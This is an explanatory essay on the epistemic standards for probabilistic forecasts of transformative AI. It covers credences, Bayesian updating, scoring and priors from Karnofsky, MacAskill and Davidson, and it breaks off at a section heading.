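# Epistemic standards for probabilistic forecasts of transformative technology

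## What does it mean to give a probability to something that has never happened?

A probabilistic forecast of transformative technology gives the probability that an invention able to remake society will arrive by some date. For example, Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance of "transformative" artificial intelligence (AI) within the next twenty years at 10% or more. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which used the estimate to help decide how much priority to give the risks of AI. He also wrote that there was "no solid basis" for such an estimate and that trying to make one might be futile. The two statements are consistent, but it is not obvious what the number can mean to someone who also accepts the disclaimer.

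### Transformative technology

A transformative technology is one that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky set this demanding standard for AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare it with what economic historians call general purpose technologies, inventions such as the steam engine or the computer that start out crude, spread into many uses and lead to further inventions elsewhere. Electricity, the usual example, changed daily life almost everywhere. But they judge that it did not, on its own, change the nature of civilisation as farming did, or shift measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did.

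Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, found that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually refers to a far smaller change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) still uses the definition, and adds that the transition would take much less time than the earlier ones.

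Karnofsky's longer version of the definition covers three kinds of AI, none of which has to resemble a person. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing some other revolutionary technology. The second could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly human cost. The third is AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drove a transition of the same size by itself. Karnofsky conceded that this definition was still "far from precise".

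### The intelligence explosion

Much of the interest in AI as a transformative technology goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". This hypothesised event is also called the Singularity.

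The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later broke the argument into three steps that one can accept or reject separately: there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after that, machines more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, stops capable designers from using their abilities. For simplicity, Chalmers also assumes that "intelligence" is a single thing that one can measure and compare across systems, which others dispute.

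Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since questioned this, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares this to a pile of uranium, where the reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out. Self-improving machines would likewise soon stall if every gain in performance took exponentially more computing power. If the number is slightly above one, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, to a doubling time of between a month and a year according to a prediction he cites from the economist Robin Hanson. If it is well above one, a machine improves itself faster than the world around it can respond.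 Good's argument shows that a feedback loop could exist but not how strong it would be, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to judge its strength.

Irving John Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*), but nobody did. In 2010, Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". A missed deadline alone would not refute either forecast, because a person who thinks something slightly more likely than not expects to be wrong nearly half the time. Whether Good made a mistake depends on what his probability was a statement about.

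### Frequencies and credences

One long-established view holds that a probability is a frequency. The probability that a smoker dies before seventy, for example, is the share of smokers who do. To get a frequency for a new case, one compares it to a set of past cases, called the reference class. Insurers reason this way, and so do most people when they think about dice.

The view fails for events that happen only once. If a coin is tossed once and then destroyed, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists elections, wars and assassinations among the events it affects. Some frequentists respond by defining probability as the frequency the trial would approach if it were repeated forever. Richard von Mises, who developed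 that idea most fully, accepted that it makes the phrase "probability of death" meaningless when applied to one named person. By that standard, Karnofsky's 10% is also meaningless, since the twenty years after 2016 happen only once.

One can try to treat the probability as a frequency by grouping the event with similar past events. Karnofsky notes that two transitions of comparable size have occurred in about the last ten thousand years. But any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency can differ between them. The encyclopedia's entry uses the example of its author, a male, non-smoking philosophy professor, whose chance of living to eighty depends on which of those descriptions is used to classify him. The frequencies don't determine which description is right, and for AI the choice is itself much disputed.

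The alternative is to read the number as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Arbital's *Interpretations of "Probability"* illustrates this with a coin that has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand. The outcome is settled, so a person who gives 50% to heads is describing their own ignorance, and would accept a bet at even odds. Credences can apply to single events, so anyone who puts a probability on a first-ever technology and means something by it is almost certainly reporting a credence. The drawback is that credences depend on the person, so two people can give different numbers for the same event without either having miscounted.

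### What coherence requires

Credences have to meet some constraints. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory in the early twentieth century, defined a person's credence in an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose Anna gives 20% to transformative AI first arriving before 2050, 30% to its first arriving between 2050 and 2099, and 40% to its arriving before 2100. A bettor can buy from her, for 40 pence, a bet that pays £1 if it arrives before 2100, and sell her the two narrower bets for 20 and 30 pence. If the technology arrives before 2100, each owes the other £1, and if it doesn't, neither owes anything, so Anna loses 10 pence either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent when no one can make a Dutch book against them. Credences are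 coherent exactly when they obey the rules of probability, so Anna has to raise her 40% to 50% or lower one of the others.

Bets are an awkward way to measure credences about transformative technology, because a technology that might upend the economy, or do worse, can change what the winnings are worth. The encyclopedia reports a more extreme case, in which a man in Britain placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would place the bet. The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve money. He proved that, on any reasonable measure of distance from the truth, someone with incoherent credences could have held coherent ones that are closer however the world turns out.

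Coherence is a weak requirement on degrees of belief, though, much as logical consistency is on ordinary beliefs, and a consistent person can be wrong about nearly everything. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.001 and a group of worried participants put it at 0.25. The estimates differ by a factor of 250, yet neither alone exposes its holders to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Followers of de Finetti add only a rule for updating on new evidence. Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely determines what a rational person's credence should be, and in the extreme version that it fixes a single value. If they are right, at least one of the two groups has misread the evidence, but coherence can't be used to identify which.

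### Changing one's mind by the right amount

The rule for learning is Bayes' theorem. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. The theorem then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability given to the claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

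Suppose a laboratory result is four times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2060 than if it is not. Ben starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The result raises his odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Clara starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the same result raises her odds to 4 to 99, or about 4%. Both have updated correctly, and they agree about what the result shows, but they still disagree about the conclusion because Ben's starting odds were eleven times higher. Clara would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 44 to move from 1% to Ben's 31%.

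More evidence would bring them closer:

| Independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 | Ben (prior 10%) | Clara (prior 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% |
| One | 31% | 4% |
| Two | 64% | 14% |
| Four | 97% | 72% |

The prior matters little once there is enough strong evidence, but one or two modest pieces of evidence leave the posterior close to the prior. *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes by Orloff and Bloom (2022), illustrates the prior's influence with Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are strong evidence of the disease because they are ten times as common among people who have it, yet a patient with those problems still has less than a 0.1% chance of having Marfan syndrome.

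"Independent" in the table means that, whether the claim is true or false, one result doesn't make the other more or less likely. A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when this condition holds. Two impressive results from the same AI system are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, so a forecaster who multiplies their likelihood ratios will overshoot.

No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence, if any turned up, could change his mind. The same reasoning counts against giving zero to a technology merely because nobody has built it, but it doesn't help us choose between a prior of one in ten and one in ten million.

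### Keeping score

If coherence does not separate good credences from bad ones, we might judge them by outcomes. Ramsey suggested, for example, that the best credence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is now called calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Calibration uses frequencies to test a person's judgement over many questions, rather than to define what any single probability means.

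Checking calibration requires being able to determine what happened. Resolution means deciding whether a forecast came true, using criteria fixed beforehand. The question "Will AI transform society by 2036?" has no such criteria, so people would still disagree about the answer in 2036. Karnofsky wrote his longer definition of transformative AI partly to help readers imagine how they would judge whether it had arrived, but he still expected individual judgement to play a large part.

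The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Because the difference is squared, forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% expects an average score of 0.16 by reporting 80% and 0.20 by exaggerating to 100%.

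The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, which calibration alone does not measure. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which five will happen. Another forecaster gives 90% to the five that happen and 10% to the five that don't. She is slightly miscalibrated, because all of her 90% events happened, but her forecasts are far more useful. Her Brier score is 0.01.

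All of this requires outcomes, preferably many. Ben's 31% and Clara's 4% are forecasts for 2060, so nobody can score them today, and even in 2060 there will be only one outcome. If the technology has arrived by then, an observer should shift towards trusting Ben's judgement over Clara's by a factor of nearly eight, because he gave the event nearly eight times the probability. If it has not, which both of them think more likely, the observer should shift towards Clara by a factor of only about 1.4, and after more than thirty years will have learned almost nothing about which of them was the better forecaster. A government or foundation that has to act before 2060 can only examine how Ben and Clara arrived at their numbers.

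## Can a starting probability be set without knowing how the technology will work?

Ben and Clara interpreted the evidence in the same way but still ended far apart, because he started at 10% and she started at 1%. In many disputes about transformative technology, one person presents an argument, and another can't find the flaw in it but stays unconvinced because the conclusion seemed so improbable to begin with. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) treats this as a question about the burden of proof. Priors make that burden measurable, since a lower prior requires evidence with a larger likelihood ratio to reach the same probability.

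Karnofsky was defending his own estimates of the probability of transformative AI, which were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wrote that a common response is to call such a claim wild and say it needs very good arguments. He had reacted that way at first, and he wanted to know what could justify that reaction.

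### Turning "that's too wild" into a number

Karnofsky suggests that most "too wild" reactions come from a crude but relevant view of the matter that makes a claim look very unlikely, whatever the detailed case for it. For example, if a founder announces that her start-up will be the next Google, a listener may see nothing wrong with her business plan and still not believe her, because there may be millions of start-ups and almost none become anything like Google. The listener can use that view as a prior, and the founder can then try to show what makes her company different.

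He applies several such views to AI. For example, the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while the AI he describes might push growth to 100% a year or more. He replies that growth has mostly sped up over the whole of economic history, so a steady few percent looks normal only if the record starts around 1800. He also considers the history of AI hype, but thinks it is a weaker reason for doubt than people suppose.

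The argument for a low prior that came closest to Karnofsky's own past hesitation is based on the number of centuries. He gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history. The 30% is roughly his probability that AI leads to a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. The 15% also requires that whatever replaces them can set up a stable civilisation across the galaxy. But only one century can be the most important, so the prior for any one century falls as the number of centuries rises. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it could, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

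He then argues for a higher starting probability. For most of their existence, humans were few and their technology hardly accumulated. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and it has already produced computers and begun to explore the solar system. So he finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning within the next 100 centuries. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for that civilisation.

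Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence each prior demands:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 430 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |

A ratio of a few hundred is hard to reach but not unreasonable. Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiply to 256 and would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 20%. Reaching 20% from 1 in 10 million would take ten or eleven such pieces, and it's hard to think of that many independent facts about the future of AI.

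Karnofsky raised the starting probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 by asking when a long-lived civilisation would begin, instead of which of its tens of millions of centuries would matter most. This adjustment matters more than most of the arguments that follow it. It is reasonable, but it uses facts about the present, such as the recent speed of technological change. Including such facts in the prior gives the same result as counting them as evidence afterwards, as long as nobody counts them twice. Karnofsky later mentions that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, which overlaps with the facts he has already used.

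### The most influential people who will ever live

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) defends a much lower prior. He defines a time as influential if a person can do a great deal of expected good by spending resources then rather than investing them for later. He doubts that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

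MacAskill bases his prior on the self-sampling assumption, which is that before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who will ever live. A Scot with no other information would then have a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. He thinks the true number of people could be far larger.

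Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. By convention, statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive, and MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely reaches statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. The arguments that superintelligent AI will determine humanity's future are informal, and few outsiders have examined them closely. He sees no reason to treat them as millions of times stronger evidence than a trial.

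A claim with a tiny prior can still be credible. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who see the cards dealt believe what they saw. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, they suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill calls a conclusion "fishy" when a fairly plausible alternative would explain it better, as in this case. When we conclude that we are unusually important, the alternative is that we have reasoned badly. People see the events of their own time more vividly than any others, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to find the risk high. More than two thousand years ago, the philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

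MacAskill adds an argument that doesn't depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and so would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Knowledge has kept improving since then, so we should expect people after us to be better placed to use money well than we are.

The best reply to the self-sampling prior is that it leaves out things we know about ourselves. If humanity has a vast future, the prior chance of living before anyone has settled another planet is also minute, yet nobody doubts that we do. We then have to ask how influential very early people tend to be. MacAskill agrees that living this early should cause a major update. While civilisation is confined to one planet, it is small, so any given sum of money is a larger share of total wealth, and a message can reach almost anyone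 immediately.

MacAskill thinks an argument from economic growth, which he credits to Robin Hanson, is even stronger. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would end up producing 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief, and we are living through it now. MacAskill accepts that anyone who thinks it at least 10% likely that the most influential time is one of fast growth should also think it at least 10% likely that this time falls within our own 10,000 years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same figure that Karnofsky reached by another route. MacAskill can still object that the arguments favour the next few thousand years in general over this century in particular. That may well be right, but it is a far smaller objection than a starting probability of 1 in 100 million.

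The philosopher Toby Ord gave another reply in the comments on MacAskill's original 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard way for statisticians to express ignorance about how often something happens. Each century counts as a new opportunity for the decisive time to arrive, and after n centuries without it, the chance that it arrives in the next is 1/(2n + 2), however many centuries lie ahead. MacAskill objects that this depends heavily on what one counts. Counting from the start of civilisation, 100 centuries ago, gives about 1 in 200, while counting from the first anatomically modern humans, 3,000 centuries ago, gives about 1 in 6,000. He also points out that the rule would have made it very likely that the most influential people lived long ago. Both objections are fair, though self-sampling does little better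 on the first, since it requires a count of everyone who will ever live.

Neither prior gives a date for AI, so a prior on the date has to come from another source. Someone could accept MacAskill's conclusion and still expect machines to match humans by 2060, provided those machines turn out to be one important invention among many.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, considers someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. Each year she hears only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. Davidson works out what she should believe about AGI in 2021, starting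 from a puzzle posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He supposed that it rises each day with some fixed but unknown probability p, and that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of N sunrises in a row is p^N, so after seeing them we weight each value of p by p^N and take the average:

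∫ p^(N+1) dp ÷ ∫ p^N dp = (N + 1)/(N + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

This is the rule of succession. It gives the same answer as counting frequencies after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AI, the recurring event is another year without AGI. There had been 64 such years by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a probability of 65/66 that the next year will also pass without AGI. The probability of 16 more such years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

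Davidson doesn't believe this number. The same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, and no one familiar with ambitious research projects would have agreed. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

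His remedy is to change the imaginary observations. Let f be the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Keep one imaginary success, but add 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/(n + 1/f), and the same cancellation as before gives the chance of success within m more years:

P = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. A smaller f reflects the knowledge that hard things take time. The table below uses n = 64 and m = 16 for the last column.

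| First-trial probability f | AGI within the first 100 years of effort | AGI by 2036, if none by 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The middle column gives the easiest way to choose f, because people have some sense of how often a scientific field achieves its central aim within a century. Choosing f this way also removes the problem with units, since a shorter trial gets a smaller f.

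Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with four groups of cases. He puts most trust in ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, then lowers the estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. This gives him a 25% chance of success within a century, or f = 1/300. He also considers technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes there have been two and, after allowing for how much faster technology now advances, puts the chance of another at about 1 in 130 per year. The chance of AGI in particular must be lower. Notable mathematical conjectures offer the best data, with about 1 in 170 solved per year of research, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

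The last comparison tests whether the method predicts too many transformative technologies. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten of them. He would expect fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, which keeps f below about 1/100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice.

### Counting researchers and computation

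Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, repeated attempts with the same chance of success each time. Counting each calendar year as one trial works poorly if the field is growing, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. So Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. A field that grows at a steady rate then gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

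The historical projects behind his choice of f were growing too, and he assumes they grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grew by about 11% a year, so each year of it counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. With f = 1/300, changing n from 64 to 159 and m from 16 to 40 in the formula raises the probability by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

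In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. In 2020 the largest training run was for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and cost around $4.6 million. Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and considered top spending of $100 million to $100 billion, so the largest training run would then use between 2,000 and 2 million times as much computation as GPT-3's. His central estimate for this version, 15%, also draws on guesses about how much computation brains and evolution have needed, as in his colleague Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors."

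| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting only from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines these by giving each version a weight of 30%, keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then shifting weight away from versions that made AGI by 2020 likely. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18% for more sceptical and more aggressive choices, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. Karnofsky reports about 13% by 2060, with a range from 3% to 25%.

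Karnofsky's burden of proof is much smaller under these priors. Moving from 13% to his 50% by 2060 takes a likelihood ratio of about 7, and moving from 20% to his two-thirds by 2100 takes a ratio of 8. Two good pieces of independent evidence would be enough. He adds that his forecasts are for transformative AI, which might arrive without AGI and so may be somewhat more probable. The ratio he needs for closely related claims is 8 on one prior, several hundred on another and millions on a third, so it matters a good deal whether Davidson's prior deserves more trust than the others.

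### What drives the answer

The estimate depends mostly on f, the chance of success assigned to the first year, and sixty-four years of failure reduce it only slightly. With f = 1/300, the chance of success in the next year fell from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/364 at the end of 2020. With f = 1/1000, it fell to 1/1064. So a sceptic who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% can't justify that figure by pointing to decades of failed attempts. Within this framework, she needs to have believed before anyone began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

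Continued failure to build AGI should lower an optimist's expectations much more than those of someone who started with a low estimate. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and, if it was possible, set the chance of success in the first year of trying, f, at 1/20. By 2020, she should have raised the 20% to 52%. Davidson finds so large an increase implausible and takes it as a reason to keep f low.

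The starting date matters much less if ancient years are given less weight, because they contained very little technological progress. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so one might count from 5000 BC instead of 1956. With f = 1/100, this cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 0.2% if every year counts equally. When Davidson weights the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or progress in the richest countries, nearly seven thousand of them amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance is 4 or 5%.

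No such correction settles which past cases AGI should be compared with. This is the same reference class problem that the philosophy professor had with his own life expectancy, and it is harder here because the classes are vaguer. Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AGI with hard business problems, with the long wait between Charles Babbage's designs and working computers, or with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. Someone who compares AGI with the aeroplane will choose a very different f from someone who compares it with turning lead into gold.

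Davidson gives sensible reasons for treating AGI differently from alchemy. Few people now work on alchemy, attempts at it go back much further, and it deserves a higher probability of being impossible, whereas human brains prove that general intelligence can exist. But these are all judgements about what kind of thing AGI is, so a forecaster who leaves out the details of how the technology will work still relies on a rough idea of them when choosing the comparison. Using several reference classes helps because their errors may partly cancel. However, Davidson says that he chose his four because they gave him usable limits, not because they were the most relevant, and that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

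Judgements this rough also barely depend on the exact target. Davidson doubts that his choice of f would change if the definition of AGI became slightly harder or easier to meet. No one had checked the method against history when he published it. As future work, he lists collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing how well the formula would have done.

The framework's most serious omission, a deliberate one, is that the woman in isolation doesn't know what AI systems can do. Suppose AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, and she learns that three are missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous f of 1/2 for every breakthrough, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%, and the chance by 2120 is about 22%. If she learns instead that only one is missing, the chance by 2036 is 20%. The framework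 makes no use of such information, which can change the answer 25-fold, as much as lowering f from 1/100 to below 1/3000 would.

The same gap affects how the forecast changes over time. Davidson calculated that if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Much of the drop comes from the shorter remaining period, eleven years instead of sixteen. The drop would be the same whether AI systems had stopped improving in 2021 or improved enormously, as they did. Davidson acknowledges this limitation. He offers the number as a starting point for people who will go on to study the technology, and says that the more they trust what they find, the less they should rely on his prior. The prior is useful mainly for showing that a few decades of failure don't make success in the next few decades absurd.

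### One in a million

Some sceptics would reject the whole range from 1% to 18% as far too high. The Global Priorities Project published an online calculator for the risk from AI, in which the lowest option for the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%. Several people complained that this was too high, and one put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Scott Alexander answered them in 2015 on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

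Alexander's main evidence comes from experiments with true-or-false trivia questions. People who said they were 99% sure of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who claimed only a one in a million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time, or fifty thousand times as often as they thought. To justify one-in-a-million confidence about technology, Alexander points out, a person would have to make a million comparable predictions about the coming century and get only one wrong. Confident claims that a technology is impossible also have a poor record. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande told the French Academy that no one could build a hot-air balloon, less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers flew one.

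Putting the chance of human-level AI at one in a million also commits the sceptic to views on questions she may never have considered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers will build the equivalent of a rat's brain this century, and a 10% chance that getting from there to a human mind is only a matter of scale. Then the chance of human-level AI is at least 1%. To defend her number, she must be almost certain that this route will fail and that every other route will too, including those nobody has thought of.

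Alexander grants that very small probabilities are sometimes justified. We can say that a lottery ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning because we have a well-understood model, with millions of tickets and one winner. A claim also shouldn't start near 50% just because it is either true or false. A specific religious doctrine is one of a vast number of possible doctrines, so it should start much lower. But a model can be precise and wrong. In 2015 one could have said that Hillary Clinton had a 1 in 150 million chance of becoming president the next year, since about that many Americans were eligible. Alexander also describes an investment bank whose model gave its trading strategy a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed them soon afterward, in the financial crisis.

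MacAskill's prior has the same form as the lottery argument, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that we are like randomly drawn tickets. Suppose someone accepts his figure of 1 in 100 million if self-sampling is the right way to set the prior, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it isn't, in which case the prior should be 1 in 1,000. That small doubt about the method raises her overall prior to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than his.

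Alexander's argument doesn't give the sceptic a number to use instead. His 10% figures are only illustrations, and one could invent a chain of 10% chances leading to almost anything. The trivia experiments count equally against an enthusiast who is 99.9% sure that AGI will arrive this century. The experiments make one in a million very hard to defend, but they don't help in choosing between Clara's 1% and Ben's 10%.

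## What happens when a forecast is built from a chain of conditional probabilities?

A forecaster who can't decide between 1% and 10% for a whole claim may find its parts easier to judge. Decomposition means splitting the claim into steps, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

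This is a theorem, so it holds for anyone whose credences are coherent. Someone who assigns a 50% probability to machines being able to do most scientific research by 2060, and 40% to those machines transforming the economy if they exist, must assign at least 20% to a transformed economy. Estimating the probability of B given A is hard because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which A has happened and ask what else would be true there. This can be very different from judging B on its own.

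### Nielsen's reasonable person

The physicist Michael Nielsen used the method in an early blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* Intelligent people had told him with utter certainty that the idea was nonsense, and others were just as certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. He drew three steps from a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and gave the first a deadline of 100 years. In these steps, people build computers of at least human intelligence (A), those computers quickly and repeatedly improve themselves until they far exceed us (B), and the world then changes beyond recognition (C).

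Nielsen asked which probabilities someone could reasonably assign at each step if they admit how little anybody understands about brains and machine intelligence. He did not argue for a particular number.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| B given A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| C given B | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen would find it hard to take seriously someone who gave A a probability of only 1%, because that would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and he thinks nobody has one. He says the same of 99%, since there may be an unknown obstacle, or civilisation may suffer a major setback first. He also cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Multiplying the lowest values in all three of his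 ranges still gives a probability of 1 in 500. He concludes that a thoughtful person must either treat the Singularity as a serious possibility or have a carefully argued insight into why it won't happen.

This works against flat dismissal, much as Scott Alexander's argument about one-in-a-million confidence does. But a reader asked in the comments what would stop the same reasoning from giving respectable odds to any poorly understood claim, such as teacups in the sky. Nielsen answered with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, moved to an orbit around Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, and their engineers control the weight so tightly that they would notice a teapot. That is a good reason for a very low probability, but it depends on knowing a lot about spacecraft, so it doesn't help with a made-up claim that nobody knows much about.

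Another reader suggested adding a step between B and C, requiring that the machines care about the physical world instead of disappearing into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because P(C given B) already equals the product of the two smaller steps. This is mathematically correct, but the reader pointed out that Nielsen's way of choosing ranges would give each smaller step 20–90%, so their product would run from 4% to 81%. The sceptic's minimum would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500 without any new evidence about machines.

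### Carlsmith's six premises

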